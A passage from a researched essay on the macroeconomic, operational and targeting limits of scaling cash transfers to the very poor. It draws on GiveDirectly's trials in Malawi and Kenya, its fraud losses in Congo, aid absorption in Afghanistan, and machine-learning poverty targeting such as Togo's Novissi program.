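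If people can move money freely across borders, some of them buy foreign assets when the dollars arrive and bring the money home over several years, which spreads out the pressure on the currency. If they can't, and the central bank doesn't buy the dollars either, imports have to rise or exports fall right away. With free movement, the effect on the rest of the country can turn positive, especially under a fixed exchange rate. There, a central bank that wants to stop its currency from strengthening cuts interest rates, which also encourages people to spend.

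A simplified example shows why a trial can't detect the loss. Suppose each dollar transferred raises output in the paid area by $1 but lowers output by 25 cents through the exchange rate, with the loss spread evenly over the whole country. A $60 million program in one small district then costs the country $15 million in lost output, which cancels a quarter of the gain. But that loss is only about 0.1% of Malawi's GDP, and the exchange rate hardly moves, so the loss goes unnoticed.

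Now suppose the program covers a share *n* of the country. The paid area bears that share of the loss, so its net gain per dollar is 1 − 0.25*n*. This is almost $1 in a tiny district, about 88 cents at half the country, and 75 cents when everyone gets paid, the same as the national gain. Yet researchers who compared paid and unpaid areas would find a gain of $1 at every scale short of full coverage, because both areas suffer the same loss per person, which cancels out in the comparison.

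Mendes and colleagues conclude that a scaled-up program in Malawi would probably raise output less per dollar, both locally and nationally, mostly because of the limits on moving money. This is a prediction from a model, and the Chiradzulu trial can test only the local part. Even with a multiplier of zero, Malawians could consume or invest what the donors gave them, so a small effect on output wouldn't make the program a failure.

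Two other models of Malawi also suggest that consumption responds more easily than production. Ngalawa (2015) found that doubling foreign aid raised consumption but harmed production. Buera, Shin and Singh (2026) simulated a large cash program and found big but temporary gains in consumption. The effect on productive capital lasted longer, which gives some reason for optimism about the period after the money is spent.

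### Countries that paid most of their people

National programs show the effects of giving money to a very large number of people, but the best-known ones used domestic funds. In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of subsidized fuel, electricity and bread, and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate. Inflation rose from around 10% to over 20% within about a year and later passed 30%. Higher energy prices would have caused some inflation even without the payments, and tighter sanctions then helped to push down the rial. Because the payment was fixed in rials and Iran didn't raise it as prices rose, it lost most of its value.

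Brazil's emergency payments in 2020 seem to have had little effect on prices. Allen and Gentilini cite an estimate that a 1% increase in the grant raised consumer prices by 0.013%. If that estimate applies to the grant, the whole program amounts to about a hundred such increases and would have raised prices by about 1.3%. Allen and Gentilini get 0.156% because they multiply by 12, having put the payments at 12% of national income, but this treats a 1% increase in the grant as if it were a grant worth 1% of national income. An increase of 1.3% is still modest, though the pandemic had also left many shops and workers idle and the payments partly replaced lost earnings.

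South Africa's grants cost about 3.5% of GDP. Allen and Gentilini report that the grants had no significant effect on inflation overall or in any broad category of goods, although meat prices rose in some subsamples. Their method removes any price change shared by the whole country, so the result is reassuring about local price differences but provides little evidence about national inflation.

Research on growth in Brazil also compares places within the country, so it can't show how much Brazil as a whole gained. According to the San Francisco Fed page, a state that received extra payments worth 1% of its GDP from Bolsa Família, a long-running cash program, grew 2 to 3 percentage points more than other states. The gains were mostly in industries that serve local customers.

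These programs can't be used to test for Dutch disease, because a government that pays people with taxes, borrowed money or newly printed money brings in few or no additional dollars. If recipients then buy more imports, the currency tends to weaken rather than strengthen. No country has yet received enough foreign money to give most of its people a large lump sum.

### Paying every adult in Malawi

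The Chiradzulu trial, the largest randomized trial of unconditional cash so far, amounts to about $65 million, or 0.5% of Malawi's yearly GDP of roughly $13 billion. A Center for Global Development post describes a larger program, averaging $670 for each of 185,000 adults across the district, for a total of $124 million, or nearly 1% of GDP. Part of the difference may come from villages that receive no money in the trial. The trial's registration, *The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger 2026), implies that about 40% of the district's villages receive money if half of its large areas are in the high-saturation group.

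Malawi has about 21 million people, roughly half of them adults. The table shows the cost of paying all 10.5 million adults.

| Program | Total | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Chiradzulu trial | About $65 million | 0.5% |
| $550 for every adult | $5.8 billion | 44% |
| $670 for every adult | $7.0 billion | 54% |
| $550 for every adult, spread over ten years | $580 million a year | 4.4% a year |

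Paying everyone $550 would cost almost 90 times as much as the trial. To absorb the money within a year, Malawi would have to widen the gap between its imports and exports by 44% of GDP. Even that percentage may be too low, because dollar figures for GDP normally use the official exchange rate. At the parallel rate, Malawi's annual GDP would be only about $5.7 billion, and the $550 payments would add up to the same amount. A transfer that large relative to Khongoni's economy caused little inflation there, but Khongoni's traders could restock from the rest of the country. If all of Malawi received the money at once, traders would have to import far more.

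The payments would fall within the range of ordinary aid if they were spread over ten years. The countries in Rajan and Subramanian's 1980s data received aid averaging 5.3% of GDP. If their estimate applied to household cash, an additional 4.4% of GDP a year would slow the growth of exporting industries by about 2 percentage points a year relative to other industries. The true effect could well be smaller, for the reasons given above. Their manufacturing data also don't cover tobacco and other farm products, which make up most of Malawi's exports.

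The effect on the currency also depends on what other donors do. Foreign donors have paid for up to 95% of Malawi's own cash program for its poorest families, and they are now withdrawing. New transfers that only replace lost aid would leave the total supply of dollars roughly unchanged. An AI allocator would therefore need to track all foreign money entering and leaving a country, including money from other funders.

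An AI allocator would also need to consider how many countries to pay. Suppose it had to distribute $1 billion within six months and sent all of the money to Malawi, because people there are among the poorest in the world. The inflow would equal 7.7% of yearly GDP, about 15 times the size of the trial. If the money were divided among ten economies of the same size, each would receive about 0.8% of its GDP, less than GiveDirectly's planned payments in Chiradzulu.

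## How much payment systems, charities and public services can absorb

Even when a country can absorb a charity's dollars, a shortage of phones, identity documents, banknotes or staff can make it hard to get the money to each household.

### From the donor to the recipient

GiveDirectly begins with a census of the village and later returns to register the people who qualify. In Malawi, it works with the government on national ID enrollment to confirm who is eligible. Recipients also need a phone, which the charity offers for about $15, usually taken out of the first payment. The Associated Press reports that GiveDirectly secured investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones.

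A recipient's SIM card is registered to their ID and protected by a PIN, so it works much like a bank card for a mobile money account. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) describes an audit before payment, another afterward, and a follow-up call.

Recipients get banknotes from a mobile money agent, often a shopkeeper, who accepts an electronic transfer and hands over cash. If 300 adults in a village each receive $550 on the same day, they hold $165,000 in total, but an agent with $1,000 in cash can pay only one of them in full before fetching more. Recipients can leave money in their accounts or pay some shops by phone, but a program that pays many villages at once still needs agents with a lot of banknotes.

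Emergencies make cash even harder to find. UNICEF's *When a phone becomes a lifeline for families in emergencies* describes a text-message survey that more than 9,000 families in the Democratic Republic of Congo answered within a week. Most importantly, they confirmed that they could safely reach a working cash point. After two earthquakes in Venezuela, where banknotes were scarce and sanctions limited the ways to pay, GiveDirectly took 21 days to get cash to about 3,700 people.

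### Which steps software can speed up

Software can greatly shorten the time it takes to find and pay people. Flowminder, which uses mobile phone data to detect where people have fled, says its method cut the time to pay displaced people in Congo from 100 days to under ten. An independent evaluation summarized by GiveDirectly found that payments there arrived as soon as six days after families fled. Over half of recipients got their money the day after they signed up.

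But less contact with recipients can mean more fraud. In 2025, GiveDirectly's remote program for displaced people in Congo lost 2.98% of its money to known fraud, 11 times the charity's overall rate, according to GiveDirectly's *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026). The charity now delays payments by 30 minutes to prevent theft by mobile money agents, and checks more carefully that the right people get the money. Early results suggest these changes have reduced theft and bribes.

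When GiveDirectly met recipients in Malawi in person only at the census, and not again at registration, the share of enrolled people who didn't qualify reached 9.8% in August 2025. Staff made extra unplanned checks before paying anyone on the list, which brought the share down to 0.8%.

Software can flag suspicious accounts, but somebody has to investigate them. GiveDirectly opened 22,038 audit cases in 2025, about one for every 20 people it paid. Investigators confirmed half of the suspected thefts and 29% of the suspected ineligible enrollments. In Uganda, they confirmed only 1.4% of suspected ineligible enrollments, so a system that automatically blocked everyone it flagged would have cut off many people who had done nothing wrong.

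The charity also recorded 1,772 safeguarding cases, mostly conflicts within households. It counted cases whether or not the money had caused them. It closed 77% within 30 days, short of its 90% target. Some places have no medical or legal services to refer people to. At the 2025 rates, a program that paid a million people would generate about 50,000 audit cases and 4,000 safeguarding cases.

In 2024 GiveDirectly spent $33.3 million on staff, $3.0 million on telecoms and software, and $1.7 million on mobile money and banking, according to its *Financial Statements* (2025). Cheaper payments would therefore save little unless software also replaced much of the staff's work.

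### The theft in Congo

GiveDirectly's worst known fraud began with an exception meant to protect recipients. Recipients normally register their SIM cards with an independent mobile money agent. In South Kivu, in eastern Congo, reaching the nearest agent often meant a long journey through dangerous areas, so the charity let its own enrollment staff register the cards.

Some staff registered SIM cards in recipients' names, kept them, and put different cards in the recipients' phones. When payments began in August 2022, the money went to the cards the staff had kept. Mobile money agents and former employees helped them move it. The conspirators had also recruited people in every department that should have caught them, including the audit team and the call center, and these people suppressed complaints. They chose the most remote villages because people there were unlikely to complain.

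Newly hired auditors found signs of fraud in another Congolese program in January 2023, five months after the first thefts. GiveDirectly eventually put the losses at just under $1.2 million, of which it had recovered $11,500 by November 2023. The losses equaled 0.8% of the $144 million it delivered worldwide in 2022, but the fraud was concentrated in one program, where the thieves diverted the payments of about 1,900 of 5,191 families, more than a third. Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* compares the charity's first estimate of the loss, $900,000, with a two-year budget of $7 million. On those figures, staff stole about 13% of the budget in six months.

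Families also suffered when promised money never came. One mother told The New Humanitarian, in an article republished by The African Mirror, that many people had borrowed against it. GiveDirectly stopped the program, then began restarting it village by village in February 2024. It promised to repay the families whose money had been stolen, but some waited about two years.

An AI system that monitored only the charity's records could have missed this theft, because the accounts were in the right names and the staff who were supposed to check them were lying. The charity now uses machine learning to look for discrepancies. It has also set up an external hotline for whistleblowers and direct contact between senior managers and community leaders, which give it information that local staff can't filter.

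### Comparing losses

The table shows how much GiveDirectly delivered and how much of it the charity knows it lost. The 2023 amount is estimated from its accounts by adding new grants to the fall in grants it still owed.

| Year | Delivered | Known losses to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $144 million | 0.8% in Congo alone |
| 2023 | About $132 million | 0.31% |
| 2024 | $126 million | 0.19% |
| 2025 | $146 million | 0.27% |

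These rates look low compared with the usual benchmarks. GiveDirectly's *2024 Risk Report* (2025) cites a British government estimate that public bodies lose 0.5% to 5% of their spending to fraud, and a fraud examiners' association's estimate that a typical nonprofit loses 5% of its revenue. A former head of counter-fraud at Oxfam GB estimated losses at 2% to 5% of an organization's income.

The comparison favors GiveDirectly because the benchmarks estimate all fraud, while the charity counts only the fraud it has found. In 2025 its auditors followed up directly with 17.3% of recipients. But GiveDirectly includes bribes and thefts that happen after recipients get their money, which many organizations leave out. Its losses are probably modest for an aid organization, but these figures can't show that it loses a tenth as much as others. GiveDirectly also says independent reviews have found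 cash no more prone to diversion than other aid, which is plausible because thieves can steal food at every stage from the supplier's warehouse to the village.

### Could GiveDirectly deliver billions a year?

In a 2023 fundraising post, GiveDirectly said it could "absorb and deliver billions more each year." Its more detailed plans have varied. In 2025, GiveDirectly said it could responsibly deliver an extra $250 million within a year and set a goal of $5 billion by 2035. The Center for Global Development cites a claim of $1.4 billion within a few years. By September 2026, GiveDirectly planned to be ready for $5 billion *a year* by 2028.

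GiveDirectly's actual volume barely grew between 2022 and 2025. To deliver $5 billion in 2028, it would have to more than triple its volume every year for three years. Its staffing needs would depend mostly on the number of recipients, because paying someone $1,000 costs about the same as paying them $100. With transfers of $700, up from an average of about $330 per recipient in 2025, $5 billion would reach about 7 million people, 16 times as many as in 2025. Unless each employee could handle more recipients, GiveDirectly would need almost 19,000 staff, compared with the 1,158 who worked there at some point in 2025. The 2025 ratio of staff to money would imply about 40,000, which is too pessimistic because it doesn't account for the larger transfers.

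Some evidence suggests that GiveDirectly can grow quickly. Knight (2026) reports in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* that the charity's program in Malawi has expanded to $198 million for as many as 230,000 adults in two districts. That is more than GiveDirectly delivered in all of 2025, though the program runs for more than a year. During the pandemic, GiveDirectly paid $1,000 each to nearly 200,000 American families through an app for food-stamp recipients, and up to 98% of the money reached them. But the US government had already identified these families as poor and the app already existed, while rural Malawi has no equivalent.

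GiveDirectly's fundraising fell after the pandemic, from $544 million in 2020 and 2021 to $243 million in the next two years. It closed the offices it had opened in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Yemen and cut its staff by 20%. The share of spending that reached recipients in its main African program fell from 82% at the end of 2022 to 68% a year later, partly because the charity couldn't shed staff and leases as fast as donations fell.

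A lack of donations doesn't fully explain the flat volume, either. In 2024, GiveDirectly's income exceeded its expenses by $79 million, although some of that money was reserved for particular programs or arrived too late to spend that year.

GiveDirectly's claim that it could deliver a few hundred million dollars more a year is credible, but nobody has tested its plan to deliver several billion, and it is raising money for that plan. Governments already run payment systems of this size. America's food-stamp program delivers $118 billion a year, about 800 times GiveDirectly's 2025 total. In Togo, GiveDirectly helped the government pay 138,000 people remotely, and 87% of the money reached them. Working through public systems may therefore be the fastest way to expand, at least where those systems work and people trust them.

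### When institutions get too much too fast

Giving large sums to ministries, contractors and project offices creates further problems. A household can spend $500 tomorrow, but a health ministry whose budget doubles has to recruit nurses, order medicines and supervise builders, and it may have nobody to do the supervising.

Afghanistan is the extreme case. The United States spent about $145 billion over 20 years on rebuilding the country, including its security forces. *Corruption in Conflict* (2016), a report by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, cites a rule of thumb that countries can absorb aid worth 15% to 45% of GDP. American aid exceeded 100% of Afghan GDP in 2007 and 2010.

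The inspector general's *Stabilization* (2018) found that US agencies, under pressure to secure dangerous districts quickly, spent far too much money too fast and with too little oversight. The projects often fed corruption and local conflicts, and the gains rarely lasted after foreign troops left. In *What We Need to Learn* (2021), the office added that officials had come to measure success by how much they spent. This gives officials a strong incentive to hire whichever contractor can spend the money soonest and to skip inspections that would slow the work.

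The money sent to Khongoni in Malawi was also worth about a year of local GDP, and the reported results were much better. Afghanistan was at war, so the comparison can't show that cash would have done better there. But it suggests that the ratio of aid to GDP is a poor measure of how much aid a place can absorb unless we also know who has to spend the money. An AI allocator told to disburse a budget by a deadline would have the same incentive to spend quickly that the American officials had.

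The Millennium Villages Project, led by Jeffrey Sachs, tested the big push in peaceful places. From 2005 to 2015 it invested in farming, clinics, schools and roads at the same time in rural areas of ten African countries. Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Millennium Villages Project*, compared these areas with similar villages and found significant benefits on 30 of 40 outcomes, especially in farming and health. But they found no significant effect on poverty as measured by consumption, and the project met only a third of its targets. During the project's first half, total spending in the villages was about $132 per person a year, half of it from the project.

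The project didn't fail outright, and because it ran for ten years, it is weak evidence about speed. But it shows that better services don't necessarily raise incomes. It also shows the problem with expanding before planning an evaluation. The project hadn't chosen its villages randomly, so researchers had to pick comparison villages afterward. Sachs also co-wrote the study. *Aiming High and Falling Low* (Masset and colleagues, 2020), a separate study in northern Ghana, also found no effect on poverty and concluded that some of the project's gains could have cost much less.

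### What households can't buy alone

Despite these failures, poor people need many things that cash for households can't provide. A road that costs $200,000 and is worth $300 to each of 1,000 households is worth building, since the total benefit is $300,000. But no household can buy its own piece of a road, and each would rather let its neighbors pay. GiveDirectly is testing a partial solution in Malawi by giving village committees $14,000 for local projects. That could pay for a well or a small bridge, but not a highway or a hospital.

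Clinics and schools also depend on skilled people, and giving families money for school fees doesn't train more teachers. In the Kenyan program that reduced infant deaths, hospital births clearly rose only among families who lived near a hospital.

Disease control also has the advantage that protecting one person often protects others. Insecticide-treated bed nets kill mosquitoes that would have bitten the neighbors, so families deciding only for themselves buy too few. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are providing $276 million for nets in Congo. Other programs are cheap because they reach everyone at once. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a $10.2 million grant for adding iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell expects it to reach about 30 million people a year at 17 cents each, an amount that would do almost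 nothing for them as cash.

### When cash becomes the best option

GiveWell thinks the next dollar does more good in the health programs it funds than in GiveDirectly's main program. In 2024, it estimated that cash was 2.6 times as cost-effective as its benchmark in Kenya and 3.8 times in Malawi, and that the programs it funded were at least twice as cost-effective as cash. This ranking depends partly on how much one values saving a life compared with raising a family's income.

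The advantage shrinks as funders run out of the best opportunities. Early in 2026, GiveWell lowered its minimum cost-effectiveness for grants from 8 times its benchmark to 6. Coefficient Giving has halved its minimum, to what it estimates is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. That is only about 20% above GiveWell's estimate for cash in Malawi.

Suppose the first dollar spent on health programs each year does 10 units of good, and the value of the next dollar falls by 3 units for every $1 billion spent. After *x* billion dollars, the next dollar does 10 − 3*x* units of good. If a dollar given as cash always does 3.5 units, a funder should switch to cash when 10 − 3*x* = 3.5, or after about $2.2 billion. A funder with $1 billion would give nothing to cash, while one with $10 billion would give it $7.8 billion. But if the value of health spending fell only a tenth as fast, the switch would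 come at about $22 billion, and even the larger funder would spend everything on health programs.

Nobody knows how fast the value falls. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the lower minimum might allow about $90 million in additional grants this year, which suggests a steep fall. A post in the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* is much more optimistic and suggests that new donors could spend tens of billions on proven programs. Both could be right, because the $90 million partly reflects how much GiveWell's researchers can find and its grantees can use in a single year. With several years to hire and plan, they could find and use much more.

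In a note added later to its 2020 review of GiveDirectly, GiveWell said it was unlikely to fund anything less cost-effective than cash transfers, because they could absorb so much money. This still makes sense for a budget of about $1 billion. With tens of billions a year, cash itself could become less cost-effective as delivery gets harder and countries run into exchange-rate limits. An allocator would then have to recalculate the value of cash as it spent, instead of assuming that cash can absorb whatever is left over.

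### Preparing for AI money

Funders are trying to build capacity before most of the new money arrives. GiveWell says its research team has grown from 38 people to 85 in about two years. It made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. It also says the charities it funds and national health systems need to prepare. Some money is already waiting, since GiveWell (2026) raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year and directed $427 million.

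Coefficient Giving intends its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations to help charities hire, expand into new regions and prepare for much larger donations later. It calls the money a one-off surge and warns that the later donations may never come, since they depend on very volatile assets. It is also offering Launchpad Funds, which will start or expand funds for neglected problems in global health and well-being.

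GiveDirectly is buying phones and simplifying its operations. In a podcast from the software company Dimagi, GiveDirectly's chief executive, Nick Allardice, discusses evidence that 50% to 90% of programs lose much of their impact as they grow. Services may be harder to expand than cash programs. In the Center for Global Development's series, one post on education says that organizations delivering services in person struggle to expand, and another post argues for funding partnerships with countries' health systems instead of separate projects.

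The money may also get stuck before it reaches any charity. Once Anthropic's employees can sell or give away most of their shares, many will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction and let the donor choose a charity later. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) reports that these accounts hold over $300 billion in the United States. About a quarter is paid out each year, though some of that goes into other donor-advised funds, and the law sets no minimum payout. The concern is reasonable, although both men run organizations that would benefit from faster giving.

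Charities therefore have to decide whether to hire for donations that could arrive in 2027, years later or not at all. Those that wait may be unable to use the money well, while those that hire early could repeat GiveDirectly's experience after the pandemic. Funders can reduce this risk by setting money aside and promising several years of support before a charity expands.

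## Choosing recipients with statistical models

A program that can pay millions of households must still choose which ones, usually by predicting living standards from a small survey. National surveys typically cover between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people. The predictions rely on things that are easier to check than consumption, because people would have a reason to understate their consumption if it decided who got paid.

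### From predictions to payments

Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, set out the choice as a problem in statistical learning. Let *Y* be a household's consumption per person and *X* the traits a program can check, such as the roof, the number of children and the district. The program chooses a payment *t*(*X*) for each set of traits:

minimize *E*[*L*(*Y* + *t*(*X*))], subject to *E*[*t*(*X*)] ≤ *B* and *t*(*X*) ≥ 0

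*E* is the average over the population and *B* is the budget per person. The loss *L* measures how bad it is to be left with a given level of consumption. Surveyed households provide both *X* and *Y*, so a model can learn how they are related. The program then applies the rule to everyone else, using only *X*.

If *L* counts people below the poverty line, the program may do best by paying those just under it and leaving out the poorest. Sahoo and colleagues instead mostly use the poverty gap, which is the amount by which people fall short of the line. They prove that this rule never pays a poorer group less than a richer one.

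Suppose the poverty line is $2 a day and three people live alone. Amina has a thatched roof and consumes $1.00 a day. Joseph also has a thatched roof and consumes $1.80. Grace has a tin roof and consumes $5. A program with data on each person's consumption could end poverty for $1.20 a day by giving Amina $1.00 and Joseph 20 cents. A program with data only on roofs has to pay Amina and Joseph the same amount. If it splits $1.20 between them, Amina is still 40 cents short and Joseph ends up 40 cents above the line. To end poverty, it must pay them $1.00 each, which costs $2.00 a day, about 1.7 times the $1.20 needed with consumption data.

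If Grace then loses her job and falls to $1.50, she still has a tin roof. In a village with many tin roofs, the program could reach her only by paying every household with one.

In a large population, an extra cent for one type of household closes the gap only for those members who are still below the line. The best rule therefore raises payments until the share still poor is the same in every group that gets money. If that share is *λ*, the payment is:

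*t*(*X*) = max(0, *c* − *q*(*X*))

Here *c* is the poverty line and *q*(*X*) is the level of consumption that a share *λ* of households with traits *X* fall below. Suppose the line is $2.15 and *λ* is 1%. If most households of some type consume about $3 a day but 1% consume less than $1.00, every household of that type receives $1.15 per person under the rule, although most aren't poor.

### The cost of ending extreme poverty

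Sahoo and colleagues applied this method to national surveys, defining extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day in 2017 purchasing-power dollars. An updated version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) adds 11 countries and replaces the original figures.

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 34 |
| Share of the world's extreme poor | 50% | 76% |
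| Yearly cost of cutting poverty to 1% in each country | $170 billion | $211 billion |
| Cost relative to the fall in the poverty gap | 5.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Cost relative to a universal income at the poverty line | 19% | 19% |
| Yearly cost of cutting the world rate to 1% | $318 billion | $304 billion |
| Share of world GDP | 0.3% | 0.28% |

With perfect information, the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost $52 billion instead of $211 billion. About three-quarters of the money goes to people who aren't poor or gives poor people more than they need to reach the poverty line. The ratio of the two costs varies from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries, and is lowest where most people are poor, because almost any payment there reaches someone who needs it. That probably explains much of the fall in the overall ratio from 5.5 to 4.0, since the new version adds countries such as the Democratic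 Republic of the Congo, where 84% of people are extremely poor.

The cost also rises steeply as the target approaches zero. Reaching the last poor household would take something close to a universal income, because some poor people look just like their better-off neighbors in the data.

The global estimate of $304 billion a year exceeds the $223 billion that rich-country donors gave in foreign aid in 2023. The four pools of AI wealth described at the beginning total about $430 billion on paper, enough to cover about 17 months. An endowment that earned 5% a year would have to hold about $6 trillion to cover the annual cost permanently.

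### Effects outside the estimate

The calculation adds each payment to what the household already consumed and assumes nothing else changes. If recipients worked less, ending poverty would cost more, but a large drop in work is unlikely given the trial results. If they invested some of the money, the cost would fall in later years.

Price changes could undo some of the gains. A payment that lifts somebody exactly to the poverty line will fall short if food prices then rise. Poor families whom the model wrongly passes over would also face higher prices without any payment, as families just above the cutoff did in the Philippines. Extra local income would have the opposite effect, but dividing the cost by the Kenyan multiplier would be too optimistic, because the neighbors who gained in Siaya were mostly not the poor ones.

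The payments would also put far more pressure on currencies than aid does now. The average country in the sample would need payments worth 16% of its GDP every year, compared with the 7% it received in aid in 2023. Many countries could raise part of the money at home, but few could raise all of it.

The $211 billion in payments excludes delivery costs, which Sahoo and colleagues expect to be modest. They cite national programs that register households for $1 to $3 each and pay fees of up to about 3% on transfers. GiveDirectly's costs have been higher, with 68% to 82% of the spending in its main African program reaching recipients. At those rates, delivering $211 billion would cost $257 billion to $310 billion in total. Governments with existing payment systems should be able to deliver a larger share of their spending to recipients.

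The estimate also assumes recent survey data. Many households move in and out of poverty from year to year, so a rule learned from an old survey would miss more poor people and cost more for the same result. Surveys also tend to undercount refugees and displaced people, although paying all of them a full poverty-line income would add only about 0.04% of world GDP to the cost.

### Cheaper data and simpler rules

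Sahoo and colleagues tested how much the cost of reaching 1% depends on the design of the program.

| Change | Effect on cost |
|---|---|
| Every recipient in a country gets the same amount | +39% |
| The model knows only the region and whether it is urban | +45% |
| The model uses only satellite images (Togo) | +18% |
| The model uses satellite images and survey traits (Togo) | −6% |
| The model learns from 10% less survey data | +1% |
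| The poverty line is $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars | +64% |

Simple rules can therefore work, but only with large enough payments. When the researchers limited payments to about 20% of what poor people consume, a typical size for existing programs, no budget could reduce poverty very far.

Choosing recipients specifically to reduce the number of poor people did not save money, because the model then has to estimate the full distribution of consumption among similar households instead of a few points in it, which leads to more errors. Rules that minimize the poverty gap also came within 1% of the highest average log consumption possible with the same budget, so an allocator loses little by using a goal that the public can easily understand.

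Collecting more survey data seems worth the money. If 10% larger surveys lowered the cost by another 1%, the world would save about $3 billion a year by spending tens of millions of dollars on more interviews.

### Allowing for errors in the predictions

A model's predictions can be useful on average and still be wrong about most poor households. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2025) cites error rates for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries. Exclusion errors, which are poor households the test misses, averaged 72%, and inclusion errors, which are households it wrongly accepts, averaged 37%.

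Most attempts to reduce these errors involve finding better predictors, but Yamin changes how the program uses the predictions it already has. The usual approach treats each prediction as exact and sends the most money to the households with the largest predicted shortfalls. Those households' shortfalls are also the most likely to be overestimated, so the program allocates some of the money based on prediction error rather than need.

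The remedy resembles the weighted average used to pool cash trials. Each household's estimate combines its predicted shortfall with the average shortfall, and more reliable predictions get more weight. Suppose the average household falls 50 cents a day short of the line, and the model predicts that two households each fall $1.50 short. If the first prediction is reliable and gets a weight of 0.9, that household's estimated shortfall becomes $1.40. If the second is unreliable and gets a weight of 0.5, the estimate becomes $1.00. The program then spends less on the second household and can use the savings to reach others.

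In simulations with surveys from the nine countries, this adjustment reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as treating the same predictions as exact, with the same budget. It also reduced the poverty gap by the same amount with 6.7% less money. Yamin then compared each method with a program that had perfect information, using a measure that penalizes both remaining poverty and payments that push people above the poverty line. Ordinary regression achieved 15% of the possible improvement when the program treated its predictions as exact and 25% with the adjustment. A more flexible machine learning model achieved 21% without the adjustment. An AI allocator could therefore gain more from accounting for uncertainty in its predictions than from using a more sophisticated model.

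### Togo's Novissi program

When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households, and its last census was nine years old and had no data on wealth. In April it launched Novissi, which paid people about $10 every two weeks through mobile money. The program began with informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified from the voter roll.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped extend the program to the countryside, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). A model had estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometer square in Togo from satellite images, and they used its estimates to identify the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. To choose people within those cantons, they surveyed thousands of mobile subscribers, matched the answers to records of each person's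 phone use, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The program could afford to pay 29% of people in the cantons.

The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have reached. The national program is a simulation.

| Method | Rural program | National program |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
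| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Poorest occupations | 41% | 52% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 22% | 24% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 63% |
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |

In the rural program, the phone model clearly beat the alternatives that Togo could have used, although it missed 53% of the poorest. The original rule did worse than a lottery, but it was meant to help people who lost work because of the lockdown.

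Two details weaken the result. First, the team couldn't measure consumption over the phone, so it defined the poorest people in the rural program with a proxy means test. That test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption, so the 47% measures how well one prediction agrees with another. Second, in the national simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone-based method had almost no advantage over choosing cantons, and paying farm workers did slightly better. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that phone data substantially outperformed geographic targeting in Togo, which fits the rural program but would be a poor guide to a national one.

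The proxy means test did best in the simulation, but Togo had no register to run it on. Its score also overstates how accurate it would be in practice, because the researchers calibrated the test perfectly to the survey, while real tests lose accuracy as they age.

Phone-based models also become less accurate quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who belonged to the poorest group fell by 10% to 14%. A similar drop in the rural program would lower that share from 47% to about 41%, barely better than choosing the poorest prefectures. An allocator that trained its model once and used it for several years could lose all the benefit of using one.

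### Questionnaires, phone records and local knowledge

Phone models have the advantage in an emergency because they are faster to build. According to *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty program in Afghanistan, researchers can train one in a few weeks, while a proxy means test or a community selection process typically takes many months or years. The study also found that phone and survey data together identified the poor better than either did alone.

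With more time, the best method depends largely on how much money the program has for each household it screens. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that a short eligibility questionnaire costs about $8 per household. In their simulated program to end extreme poverty in Togo, using questionnaires instead of satellite images added $16 million in survey costs but saved $272 million in payments. Novissi's rural expansion had about $4 million for 154,000 registrants, or $26 each. Visiting every registrant would have used about 30% of the budget.

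*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared a proxy means test, phone records and nominations by community members in Bangladesh. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but phone records were more cost-effective for national programs that screen very many households. This fits the Togo calculation, since phone records save the most when a program screens many people and can give each only a little.

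Local people may know things that neither a questionnaire nor a phone record contains. In Malawi, chiefs asked to help the needy tended to give farm supplies to households that would gain more from them than the households a strict proxy means test would have chosen. The chiefs may have considered how much each family would benefit as well as how poor it was.

### Need and impact

Nearly every program tries to find the poorest households. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether those households gain the most from cash, using data on 4,749 eligible households from the GiveDirectly experiment in Siaya.

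Their models used 16 household traits, such as size, assets and members' ages, to predict how much each person would consume without the transfer and how much the transfer would raise the household's total consumption. The researchers then compared the half of households predicted to be neediest with the half predicted to gain the most. Some households were in both halves.

According to the 2022 working paper, the neediest half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most from the transfer. But the transfer raised consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most. Household size was the best predictor of both need and gain. Larger families tended to be less poor per person and to benefit more, perhaps because they could spare an adult to start a business. The neediest households more often had a very young or elderly head. The households that gained most were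 more likely to have sought a loan, which suggests that they had plans but lacked the money for them.

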